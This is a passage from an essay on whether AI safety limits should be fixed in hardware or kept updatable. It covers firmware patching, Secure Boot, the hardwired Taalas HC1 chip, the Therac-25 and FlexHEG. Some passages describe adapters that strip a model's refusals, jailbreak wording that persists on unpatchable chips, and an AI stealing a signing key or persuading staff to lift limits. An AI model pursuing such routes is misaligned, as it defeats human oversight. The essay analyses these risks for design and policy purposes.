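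Server makers then have to prepare firmware for each model. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) estimated that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Companies also respond at different speeds. On 8 April 2026, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) told AMI and Cisco about a different UEFI flaw. AMI's statement confirming that it was affected is dated the next day, while Cisco's is dated 7 September. Cisco had a variation of the flaw, which may explain part of the difference.

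The last step, installing the update, can take the longest. *Exploring BMC Vulnerabilities*, a podcast from the firmware security company Eclypsium, discusses why owners put off updates. A maker may bundle a few security fixes with many other changes, which can alter settings or cause compatibility problems, so the owner has to test everything again. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes an attack on HP devices through a flaw that HP had fixed four years earlier, but the owners had not installed the fix.

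### The certificates that expired in 2026

Giving a rule an end date can stop people from neglecting it. Microsoft did this with the certificates behind Secure Boot on Windows PCs. A certificate is a signed file that links a public key to its owner and states when it is valid. In 2011 Microsoft issued three fifteen-year certificates, and PC makers put them in the firmware of almost every Windows computer from 2012 onwards. The firmware uses them to decide which start-up programs to trust and who may change the list of trusted programs. Two expired in June 2026 and the third in October.

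Computers with the old certificates kept working because UEFI firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a start-up program, since the computer's clock may be wrong at that point. After that date, however, Microsoft could no longer issue new start-up software under the old certificates, and a computer that trusted only those would reject software signed under the new ones. Microsoft therefore had to get the new certificates onto existing computers or lose the ability to repair their start-up software.

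Microsoft had created the replacement certificates in 2023, and PC makers built them into most new computers over the next two years. Microsoft sent them to older computers through Windows Update in stages, starting with types of computer on which the change had already worked. Some computers first needed new firmware from their maker. The maker also had to sign the replacement for the certificate that authorises changes to the list of trusted programs. If a maker had closed or lost its key, Microsoft could not supply that signature.

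According to Microsoft's guidance, a computer that missed the replacements still starts and receives ordinary Windows updates, but it cannot receive new protections for the start-up stage, such as a repaired boot program or additions to the list of banned boot programs. Its start-up protection can no longer be updated, much as if it were stored in read-only memory. This group includes computers still running Windows 10 outside Microsoft's extended support programme, because Microsoft did not offer them the replacements.

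Expiry also did not remove trust from old software. In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Microsoft’s Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026) reported that the security firm ESET had found 11 start-up programs with known defects that still carried Microsoft's signature. These programs had left Secure Boot easy to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. Firmware that ignores expiry dates will keep accepting such programs until somebody adds them to the list of banned software. CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), which covered another group of flawed programs, told administrators to update that list. Revoking a signature requires no new hardware, but Microsoft must act first, and then the owner must too.

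The capped chip's ceiling could have an expiry date too, which would force its maker to reconsider the number every few years. The designers would have to choose what happens if nobody renews it. If the ceiling disappeared, an operator could wait for the date. If the chip stopped working, a bankrupt maker could leave customers with useless hardware. If the old ceiling stayed in force, as the old certificates did, the rule would become permanent if nobody got around to renewing it.

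### Abandoned devices

Makers eventually stop writing updates. Akamai, a web security company, withheld details of a camera flaw because the maker no longer supports the firmware and will not fix it. The camera's software can technically be replaced, but for its owner the flaw is about as permanent as one in a boot ROM.

A manufacturer's promise to fix "supported" products can leave out many machines. In 2024 the security firm Binarly reported PKfail, a problem with the keys that control Secure Boot on hundreds of computer models. According to SecurityWeek, the first affected firmware dates from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024. Supermicro and Dell issued fixes. HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu said that none of their supported products were affected, but those statements didn't cover older models they no longer supported.

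AI chips might get better support than cheap cameras, because the chips' owners are large customers with contracts. But a maker has less reason to keep testing firmware for a chip it stopped selling years ago, even though data centres may still be using it.

### Attacks through the update route

Firmware updates rely on signing keys, which attackers can steal. In the PKfail case, computers shipped with what Security Boulevard's *UEFI firmware* called "private keys that aren't private". Anyone who had such a key could approve start-up software that the affected computers would trust. PKfail resulted from carelessness, but in 2023 criminals published data stolen from the computer maker MSI, including keys for signing its firmware. Even firmware that can be updated may depend on a permanent key. Some of the stolen keys matched values burned into fuses, so MSI could not easily replace them on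 computers it had already sold.

A signer's mistake can do more damage when more machines accept its signature. CERT/CC's *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025) describes flawed programs from a small developer, DTResearch. Microsoft's certificate authority had signed them, so an attacker could use them against any computer that followed the UEFI standard, even if its owner had never installed anything from DTResearch.

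Attackers can also hide malware in firmware that can be updated. Servers have a separate controller that lets administrators install updates and monitor the machine remotely. After Supermicro patched a flaw in its version, Binarly examined the rest of the system and found two worse ones that could let attackers put lasting malware there. Binarly told Ars Technica that AI data centres were among those affected. Malware cannot rewrite a boot ROM. Even on iPhones with the checkm8 flaw, restarting the phone removed an attacker's changes.

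A thief might misuse the update route, and the maker can be pressed to misuse it too. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone that a dead gunman had used. Apple would have had to write and sign a version of iOS without the usual limits on guessing the passcode. It refused, and the government dropped the case the following month after finding another way in. The order was possible because the phone would have accepted any software Apple signed. If nobody had been able to change the limits, ordering Apple to remove them would have been useless.

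Makers may also weaken their own products, and outsiders can find it hard to tell why. Eclypsium's hosts discussed a report that the router maker ZBTLink had shipped firmware with a backdoor, a hidden means of access. They debated whether somebody had tampered with ZBTLink's supply chain, or the company had been negligent or acted on purpose.

The capped chip's maker would face similar pressure from a government that wanted a higher cap for its own projects, or from a customer about to place a very large order. Requiring several independent parties to sign each update would make it harder for the maker to give in. It would also add a step to every update, including urgent repairs, in a process that already takes months.

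### What updating is worth

Suppose a company bought a group of servers in October 2024 and plans to retire them in October 2030. The EDK II advisory appeared two years after the purchase. A server that gets the corrected firmware in January 2027 will have had a publicly known flaw for 3 months, while one that never gets it will have the flaw for 48. If r is the share of servers that get the correction, then

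average months with a known flaw = 3r + 48(1 − r)

With r at 80%, the average is 12 months, a quarter of what it would be if nobody could correct the firmware. The servers that never get the correction account for 9.6 of those 12 months, so reaching them would lower the average more than updating the other servers a few weeks sooner.

For an AI safety rule, r could be much lower, because an operator who benefits from an error in the capped chip's counter would avoid the correction, as some Switch owners did. r might rise if the chip needed regular renewals to keep working, or if inspectors checked its firmware.

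The EDK II case also does not show that a permanent version of the same code would have had the same flaw. Engineers would be unlikely to put so much networking code in a boot ROM. They are willing to include it in EDK II partly because they expect to correct it later, so the ability to update may lead to more mistakes as well as more repairs.

Even so, EDK II's users are in a much better position than people with a flawed iPhone boot ROM. If the network start-up code had been permanent, server owners would have had to stop using it or replace the hardware. Some owners will never install the update, and some old models will probably never get one, but most of the affected machines can be fixed without replacing any chips.

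## A language model fixed in silicon

Nobody can update a language model built into a chip's wiring. In February 2026 the Canadian company Taalas launched such a chip, the HC1, which runs Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B. It is the closest existing case of AI behaviour made permanent. Taalas fixed the model to make it fast and cheap to run, not to make it safe, but if the model behaved badly, owners would have the same problem as people with a faulty boot ROM.

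### How the weights become part of the circuit

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It chooses each token by doing arithmetic on the text so far, using a large set of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights.

An ordinary AI chip keeps the weights in separate memory and has to fetch them again for every token. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that reaching memory outside the chip is thousands of times slower than reaching memory on it. If each weight takes up one byte, then for a single user

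bytes to fetch per second = 8 billion × tokens per second

At 17,000 tokens a second, the speed of the HC1, this would mean fetching 136 trillion bytes every second. Graphics processors (GPUs) partly avoid this problem by using each fetch to answer many users at once. That increases their total output but doesn't give any one user a faster answer.

The HC1 doesn't need to fetch its weights because they are built into the circuits that use them. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* explains that the weights are in mask ROM, and that a single transistor both stores a weight and multiplies by it. Taalas keeps the details secret, but *Ankhdjet* (2026), which presents an open-source tool for designing chips that compute inside their ROM, gives the general idea. Chips for different models can have identical transistors and nearly identical wiring,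 with the weights determining only certain connections.

*AI baked into silicon*, a blog post about the chip's wider effects, compares the HC1's 17,000 tokens a second with about 230 for Nvidia's H200 GPU. A fast human reader reads about 5, so one second of the HC1's output would take almost an hour to read. Bajic says the chip costs a twentieth as much to build as the competing technology and uses a tenth of the power.

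Much of this gain depends on the weights being permanent. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026), a study of a different kind of chip, estimates that programmable weights would need 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as weights wired in at the factory, plus memory to store them. Companies may therefore make AI models permanent to save money, whether or not anyone thinks this is good for safety.

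### What stays changeable

The HC1 also has some rewritable memory, which holds the model's intermediate results for the current conversation. Operators can set how much text the model considers at once and load low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

Inside the model, a table of weights W turns an input x into an output Wx. An adapter adds a second, much smaller calculation:

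output = Wx + B(Ax)

W stays as the factory made it, while developers can train and replace A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. If A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16, together they have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many as W.

Even a small adapter can have a noticeable effect. Qualcomm (2025) used one to make a version of Llama 3.1 8B write for schoolchildren, and the reading level of its answers fell from about US twelfth grade to eighth grade. Qualcomm did this on its own chip, which does not have permanent weights, but the HC1 supports the same method. *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article, claims that adapters offer endless possibilities, which seems too optimistic because changing a model's style is easier than giving it abilities it never had.

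The HC1 already has one permanent shortcoming. When Taalas began the design, the industry had no standard format for very short weights, so the company devised its own and rounded the model's weights to 3 or 6 bits each. Bajic acknowledges that this made the answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. Taalas's next generation of chips uses a standard 4-bit format, but every existing HC1 will keep its 3-bit and 6-bit weights, though an adapter might recover some of the lost quality. Because the rounding slightly changed the model Meta released, safety tests of Meta's version may not apply to the one on the chip.

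### The cost of a corrected chip

Correcting the weights themselves requires making a new version of the chip. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers for a new model. According to The Next Platform, Taalas can go from a finished set of weights to working cards in two months. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, said that training a model costs 100 times as much as having Taalas make chips for it in reasonable volume.

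Larger models need more chips, each with its own wiring. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes a set of 16 chips for a model with about 15 times as many weights as the HC1's. It estimates $65 million for the first set of masks and $37 million for an update that changes only the weights. Taalas's design is different, so its costs may be lower, but even a respin that changes only the weights could be expensive for a large model.

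The two months also exclude the time needed to notice the fault, retrain the model and test the new version before the factory can start. Chips already sold keep the old model until their owners replace them. If a company had sold a million chips and could supply 100,000 replacements a month, the last owner would get one a year after the engineers finished the new weights.

### AMD's purchase of Taalas

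On 6 August 2026 the chip maker AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas. It gave speed and efficiency as its reasons and did not mention safety. Scott (2026) reported in *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* that the deal still needed regulatory approval. AMD completed it on 17 November, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, including up to $1.4 billion that AMD will pay only if certain conditions are met.

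AMD plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* doubts that the HC1 line will continue in its current form and suggests that AMD might instead hardwire selected operations into one part of a GPU. A model would be easier to correct on such a chip because the rest of the GPU would still be programmable.

Taalas describes the HC1 as a technology demonstrator. There is no record yet of a fixed model in millions of devices, or of a company trying to repair one.

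### If the model behaves badly

*AI baked into silicon* describes a hypothetical blood pressure monitor that discusses the results with its owner. Suppose a company sells a million of these with a model that can't be changed, then learns that the model sometimes recommends a dangerous combination of medicines.

The company could train an adapter on correct answers and send it to every monitor with an internet connection. This might take weeks and would need no new hardware. The adapter would probably correct the answer to the question as people usually ask it, but the old advice might come back when somebody phrased the question unexpectedly. The original weights would still be in the chip, so a monitor that lost its adapter would return to its old behaviour. The adapter also shares the rewritable memory with the conversation, so a bigger correction would leave less room for the conversation.

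A filter outside the chip could be ready sooner. The simplest would be a program that blocks any answer naming both medicines, and the company could write it without knowing why the model makes the mistake. But a filter can't correct the answers it blocks, and it will miss answers that use brand names its authors forgot. It also has to be automatic, since no human could keep up with the chip. Filters work best when the model runs as an online service, as in Taalas's demonstration, because the operator controls everything that passes in and out. If the chip is in a device, the owner may be able to switch the filter off.

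Replacing the chip is the only way to remove the old weights. It is also the slowest and most expensive remedy, it depends on people returning their monitors, and the new model could have its own faults.

Or the company could leave the model as it is. That would be reasonable if the fault were stiff prose or ignorance of recent news. If the model gave dangerous medical advice, the company would at least have to warn customers or turn off the conversation feature. *AI baked into silicon* points out that manufacturers may not mind selling devices with a model they cannot update, because an outdated model gives people a reason to buy the next device. A company with that incentive might be slow to pay for repairs.

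### How a correction route can weaken the model

Developers train language models to refuse some harmful requests, and an adapter can undo this training in the same way it corrects a mistake. *AI baked into silicon* expects that removing a model's safeguards through the HC1's rewritable memory would be harder than altering a model on an ordinary computer, but that a well-resourced attacker could still do it and the method would then spread. This may overstate the difficulty, because Taalas offers adapters as a feature, and a customer allowed to load their own might not need to break into anything.

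A chip could accept only adapters that its maker had signed. This would keep most owners from removing the safeguards, but the signing key would be as vulnerable to theft and pressure as one for firmware updates. The designers could instead leave out adapters, which would prevent anyone from training the safeguards out of the chip but also from strengthening them.

Even a chip without adapters would not guarantee good behaviour, because people can also get round a model's training with a carefully worded request. The developer of an online model can retrain it to resist such a request. On a fixed model, wording that worked once would probably work on every chip for as long as the chips lasted, unless an external filter caught it. Checkm8 was useful to forensic firms because it could not be patched, and people would have a similar incentive to search for wording that worked on a widely sold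 chip.

### Testing before manufacture and the limits on copying

*AI baked into silicon* concludes that a company must test a model's safety thoroughly before etching it into millions of chips, but concedes that today's tests are far from comprehensive.

Checking that the factory has built in the right weights is easier than checking that the model behaves safely. Ankhdjet, for example, produces the weights by three independent routes and compares the results, then checks that the chip's layout matches the intended circuit. But a chip can hold every weight correctly and still give dangerous advice. An engineer can read the ceiling on the capped chip and judge whether it is sensible, but Llama's refusals come from billions of weights acting together, so engineers have to try the model on many requests and cannot try them all.

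They can at least do much of this before manufacture. The HC1's circuits are fully digital, so a developer could run the same rounded weights on GPUs, offer the model as an online service for several months and fix the faults users report. But the model would then be older when the chips arrived. *AI baked into silicon* notes that developers release new frontier models about every six months, and that large orders of fixed chips make sense only if the model stays useful for years.

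Testing a permanently fixed model is more worthwhile in one respect, because the results remain valid as long as nobody adds an adapter. A developer can change an online model at any time, which some users dislike for other reasons. The Next Platform recalls how unhappy people were when OpenAI moved them from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

The same blog post is more reassuring about copying. Anyone can copy a file of weights and pass it on to millions of people, but someone who wants to misuse a model on a chip has to get hold of the chip. The number of chips therefore limits how far a harmful model can spread, and the maker can stop producing more.

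This offers no protection for the HC1, because Meta has already released Llama's weights for anyone to download. It would matter more if a company put a secret model on a chip, and The Next Platform speculates that OpenAI or Anthropic might order chips for their models. Even then, a well-equipped laboratory might be able to copy the weights from the silicon into a file. Hobbyists recovered the code of the PlayStation 2's security chip partly by examining the bare silicon, though billions of weights on a modern chip would be far harder to read.

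Even a thousand HC1s could together write 17 million tokens a second. *AI baked into silicon* warns that someone could buy a few thousand cheap devices and use them to spread disinformation. It treats help with biological weapons as a lesser concern, because the cheapest and most common chips will hold the least capable models.

The limit on copying makes a bad model easier to contain but doesn't help people who already own one, so it is a poor reason to test less. It does make a cautious release more useful. A company could order a few thousand chips and wait for complaints before ordering a million. If the first batch had a serious fault, the company would have only those chips to replace, because their owners could not have made more.

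## The case for limits that nobody can change

Taalas made its model permanent to save money. Some people want safety limits to be permanent for a different reason: anyone who can change a limit can also remove it.

A thief can steal the key that authorises changes to the limit, as happened to the computer maker MSI. An owner in a hurry may raise the limit for one urgent job and never lower it again. A government can order the maker to weaken it, as a US court ordered Apple to do in 2016. An AI that can write code and operate computers could steal the key itself or talk an employee into using it. If nobody can change the limit, none of these methods works, and the designers don't have to guess which one somebody will try.

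Small risks also add up over a chip's life. If q is the chance that somebody wrongly removes the limit in a given year, then

chance of at least one removal in T years = 1 − (1 − q)^T

Suppose each of the four routes has an independent 1% chance of succeeding each year. Then q, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year, is about 3.9%, and the chance of at least one removal in ten years is about 33%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows how a small yearly risk can become a large one over a decade. Restoring the limit may not help much if somebody has already used the gap to train a dangerous AI system and copy it elsewhere.

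A permanent limit can also be easier for rivals to trust. Two companies that agree to cap their training runs may each suspect the other of planning to lift the cap in secret. If neither can lift it, and each can inspect the other's chips, they have less reason to cheat first.

All of this assumes that the limit is a good one and that the hardware really enforces it.

### Young's argument that rules about harm are incomplete

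Robin Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, gives a more theoretical reason to look beyond software. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification of an ambiguous idea such as harm can be complete, and proposes physical limits on AI-controlled machines as a backstop. The central claim is

I(O; I) < H(O)

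O is the true answer to the question of whether a situation is harmful. The I inside the brackets is the specification, which is everything the AI system has been given about harm, including rules and training examples. H(O) is the entropy of O, or how uncertain the answer is, in bits, before anyone consults the specification. H(O) is 1 bit if half of all situations are harmful and 0 if none are. I(O; I) is the mutual information, or how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The inequality means that some uncertainty always remains after consulting the specification.

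Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, an earlier and longer version of the argument, illustrates this with hypothetical figures for 1,000 decisions about which patients to treat first. If H(O) is 0.8 bits and the system's predictions capture 0.4 bits, half the uncertainty remains. Young proposes the ratio of the two numbers as a measure of how well a system is aligned with human values, and describes measuring the entropy of harm in real cases as a long-term goal.

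The proof is weaker than the conclusion. By definition,

H(O) − I(O; I) = H(O | I)

where H(O | I) is the uncertainty left after consulting the specification. Standard information theory says only that this cannot be negative. Young argues that it must be above zero because harm is external to the specification, which therefore cannot contain all the information about it. But a coin toss is external to a notebook, and a notebook that records the result correctly leaves no uncertainty about it. The proof sketch in *What is Harm?* simply assumes that something is missing.

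Young's examples are more persuasive. Chemotherapy may harm a dying patient who needs comfort and benefit one whom it could cure. Doctors have argued about such cases for centuries without producing a complete definition of harm, so a chip designer is unlikely to produce one before the chip is manufactured. But if people disagree about harm because they have different values, there may be no single true answer for a specification to match, which is also a problem for the formula.

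The formula does not measure how serious the missing information is. A specification could capture 99% of the information about harm and still miss the one case that kills a thousand people.

Young's other result concerns an AI system that tries to check whether it has understood its instructions. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) shows that even a simplified version of this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Many ordinary instructions may still be easy to check. A circuit that only compares a number with a limit avoids the problem because it has nothing to interpret.

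### What the argument supports fixing

Young proposes limiting a machine's speed, force and reach in ways that do not depend on its software. The proposal is modelled on the circuit breaker, which cuts the power when the current is too high.

A moving object's energy shows why such a bound can work without a definition of harm:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A robot arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts has 40 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second and 10 joules at 1. A mechanism that keeps the arm below 1 metre per second therefore limits how hard it can hit somebody, whether the cause is a bug, a hacker or the AI's own plan.

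If every definition of harm has gaps, making one permanent also makes its gaps permanent. This is a reason to set permanent limits on measurable quantities like these instead. *What is Harm?* draws a similar contrast between harm and stress, which structural engineers understand exactly and can measure consistently.

Choosing a force limit still takes a judgement about harm. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes a robot that picks up a bag of chips so forcefully that it crushes them. A limit low enough to protect the bag might stop the same robot from lifting a crate, while a limit suited to crates would let it crush the bag or somebody's hand. A robot can also do serious harm slowly and gently, for instance by handing a patient the wrong pills. Young accepts that software must still handle such cases and presents physical bounds as an addition to it.

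Young also asks only that the bounds be independent of software, so they need not be permanent. An electrician can replace a circuit breaker with one that allows more current, but a program cannot. A robot's speed limit could work the same way, so that changing it required a person with a screwdriver. This would stop the AI or a distant thief from changing the limit, and a factory owner who wants safe robots would have little reason to defeat it. It would be much less useful on the capped chip, where the limit restricts the owner.

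A permanent limit needs to be set on a quantity that engineers can measure and whose connection to harm stays the same. A speed limit meets both conditions, because an arm moving at a given speed will hurt a person about as much in twenty years as it does today. The capped chip's ceiling is also measurable, but the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous AI system may fall.

### The Therac-25

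The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, is the classic case of replacing hardware safeguards with software. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the machine to treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which had to pass through a target and a filter on a rotating turntable. If that beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it could hit the patient at nearly full strength.

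An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state, and separate circuits to monitor the beam. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 because the computer could do much of the same work.

In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections completed within that time. The patient should have received a radiation dose of 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. The same thing happened to another patient at the hospital in April, and he died within three weeks.

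The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use it. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. The two models differed in other ways, but it is rare to find the same error on machines with and without hardware protection, and the difference in outcome is strong evidence for that protection.

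The Therac-20 also shows a drawback of such protection. Its fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired it, but because nobody was hurt, nobody found the software error until it had killed people elsewhere.

The safeguards worked because they were independent of the software, and they did not need to be permanent. The Therac-25 became safer because AECL could change machines that were already in hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not be relied on, and AECL agreed to add a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, a separate sensor for the turntable's position, and a hardware interlock.

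AECL submitted its first repair plan in June 1986 and its fifth and final revision in July 1987. The first plan had no hardware interlock for the turntable, which the FDA demanded after the sixth accident. The FDA later noticed that AECL's description of its new interlock circuit had swapped the "high" and "low" signals. If AECL had been required to make its safeguards permanent at the first attempt, it would have built them before receiving most of this criticism.

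The sixth accident, in Yakima, Washington, came from a counter error that the capped chip could also have. The software skipped a check of the turntable whenever a counter read zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press a button at one of those moments, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL corrected the error by setting the counter to a fixed number on each pass instead of increasing it. If the capped chip's counter rolled over in the same way, the chip would let very large jobs through, and nobody could correct the error.

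Measuring instruments can fail as well. In the first Tyler accident, the display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units requested. The beam was strong enough to overwhelm the chambers that measured it, which probably explains why the display showed an underdose when the patient had received an enormous overdose. A permanent limit on a physical quantity needs a sensor that still works when the quantity is far outside its normal range.

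Leveson and Turner note that few computer-related accidents result from coding errors of this kind. More often, the people who wrote the requirements left something out or did not foresee the conditions in which the system would operate. Implementing those requirements in hardware instead of software would leave the same gaps.

It has also been hard to keep hardware backups independent of software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson observes that where machines still have such backups, software often controls them.

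### When refusing does harm

Some advocates of permanent rules admit that nobody could correct a mistake in one. But they argue that designers can build the system so that, at worst, it refuses to help, and that an overcautious machine is better than one somebody could change for the worse.

The case for a permanent limit works only if any mistake in it makes the rule too strict. The turntable check on the Therac-25 was a safety rule, and when it failed, it let the beam come on. A permanent rule with an error like that would keep permitting harm.

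A safety rule that works as intended can also hurt people by stopping a machine they need. In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment, but it allowed use with extreme caution if a particular patient's need outweighed the risk. Cancer patients who go without radiotherapy may die of cancer, so switching the machine off was also risky. A rule fixed permanently in hardware would allow such an exception only if its designers had foreseen the need for one.

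*What is Harm?* gives a harder example, in which a triage AI system has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Either choice leaves someone waiting, but if the system refuses to choose because both options harm someone, all six wait. Refusing does little damage if a doctor nearby can take over, but it could be the worst outcome if the hospital was using the system because no doctor was available.

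A fixed threshold could cause the same problem. Suppose a permanent rule stops a surgical robot from performing any procedure with more than a 50% chance of killing the patient. The robot could not operate on somebody who has a 40% chance of surviving the operation and will certainly die without it.

People also get used to refusals. The Therac-25 stopped so often that operators learned to ignore the stops. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and after many kinds of fault the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key. In Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key repeatedly, and the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Canadian regulators asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after such faults, but AECL instead cut the number of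 permitted retries from five to three.

A permanent rule with no override key would have prevented those retries. But if it also stopped treatment 40 times a day for harmless reasons, the clinic would probably go back to an older machine or find a way around the rule. An attacker who learned what made a hospital's system stop could also trigger it on purpose, and the hospital could not change the rule in response.

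Refusal is a safe failure when stopping leaves things stable and somebody else can take over in time. Halting a training run on the capped chip would usually be safe, because the developer could save the work and lose only time and money, but halting a job that was directing ambulances would not. The chip performs arithmetic in both cases, so a rule that treated them differently would need information from outside the chip, which somebody would have to verify.

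### Hard constraints that Anthropic can revise

The AI company Anthropic has rules that its model Claude must never break, although the company can change them. They are part of *Claude's Constitution*, a document that describes how Claude should behave and that Anthropic uses in training. One rule is never to provide meaningful help with a biological weapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

Under most of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model is meant to weigh considerations instead of following fixed rules. In a post introducing the constitution, Anthropic explained that strict rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore keeps strict rules, which it calls "hard constraints", for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic also gives its reasons for these constraints in the constitution,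 because it wants Claude to understand and ideally agree with them.

Training makes Claude less likely to cross its hard constraints but doesn't physically prevent it from doing so, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model's behaviour may not always match the document that sets them out. Unlike a robot's speed limit, the constraints also need interpretation. In a conversation, it is usually Claude that has to decide whether answering a question about a virus would give meaningful help with a weapon or support ordinary vaccine research.

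Anthropic's hard constraints address only some of the dangers that permanence would remove. A hard constraint should hold when a user offers a clever argument for an exception, or when the model thinks of one. It gives much less protection against a thief who steals the weights and retrains the model, or against a government that pressures Anthropic. It also cannot stop Anthropic from relaxing the rule to keep up with a competitor.

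Rules that can be changed let Anthropic correct its mistakes. The constitution it published in January 2026 replaced a list of principles from 2023. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes the new document's warning that parts of the company's current thinking may later look "deeply wrong". Anthropic also revises its rules for customers every year. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* added controls for when Claude takes physical actions by itself. A chip with the previous year's policy permanently built in would lack those controls.

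But most of that update clarified existing rules. For example, the policy had already banned networks of fake accounts, and the new version gathered the scattered restrictions into one section. So a short list of prohibitions may stay sensible for much longer than the detailed wording around it, which gives some support to making a few rules very hard to change.

A developer can also make a rule harder to change without making it permanent. The blogger thezvi suggests that Anthropic promise to consult Amanda Askell, who works on the constitution, and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and to say so publicly if it overrules either. Such a promise would make a quiet change harder but leave Anthropic free to fix an error. thezvi also argues that the constitution is already hard to withdraw, because the text and people's discussions of it will spread through the data used to train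 later models.

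## Designs that fix the mechanism and let the rule change

Permanent hardware can also enforce a rule that people can still change. For example, the capped chip could have a ceiling that an agreed group could revise. Neither an owner nor an AI could lift the limit alone, but the group could still correct a bad limit.

Researchers have proposed various hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI chips, and most leave the rules open to change. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four: reports on how much computing a training run used, checks on how many chips are working together, checks on where the chips are, and licences that a chip needs in order to run. Some of these might need only new firmware. Chips appeal to policymakers because people can't copy them like software and only a few companies make the advanced ones.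 The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verifying what AI developers do.

### FlexHEG's enclosure and processor

FlexHEG is a chip design meant to let countries that do not trust each other agree on limits to AI training. The chips would check compliance without revealing anyone's secrets. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, came up with the original idea. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part report on it, which begins with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025).

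A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor. If sensors detect somebody trying to break in, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign reports about its work. Designers could also have it destroy the AI chip by blowing many of the chip's fuses. This tamper response is separate from the processor that enforces the rules, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But a false alarm could destroy a working chip, and no later update could repair it.

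The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass between them. Its firmware contains the rules. The processor can block work that breaks a rule, or just produce signed reports that the owner can show to others.

A limit on computing shows why the rules need to be correctable. Large training runs use thousands of chips, so a counter that looked only at its own chip would miss nearly all of the job. In the second part of the report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the proposed solution is for each chip to send a log along with its results. The log has a separate entry for every chip that contributed:

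total operations = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ

Here m is the number of chips and cᵢ is the highest count so far from chip i. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, A gets the correct total of 3,000. Engineers could easily make the mistake of using a single total. In FlexHEG they could correct it with new firmware, but a counter built permanently into the capped chip would keep counting operations twice.

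Firmware cannot enforce some rules, however it is updated. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches a program for security flaws. The computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so the chip cannot distinguish the two uses.

### Who can authorise a new rule

During assembly, the manufacturer gives the guarantee processor a list of authorised signers and their public keys. When an update arrives, the processor checks each signature, ignores duplicates and signatures from anyone not on the list, and accepts the update if at least k of the n listed signers have approved it.

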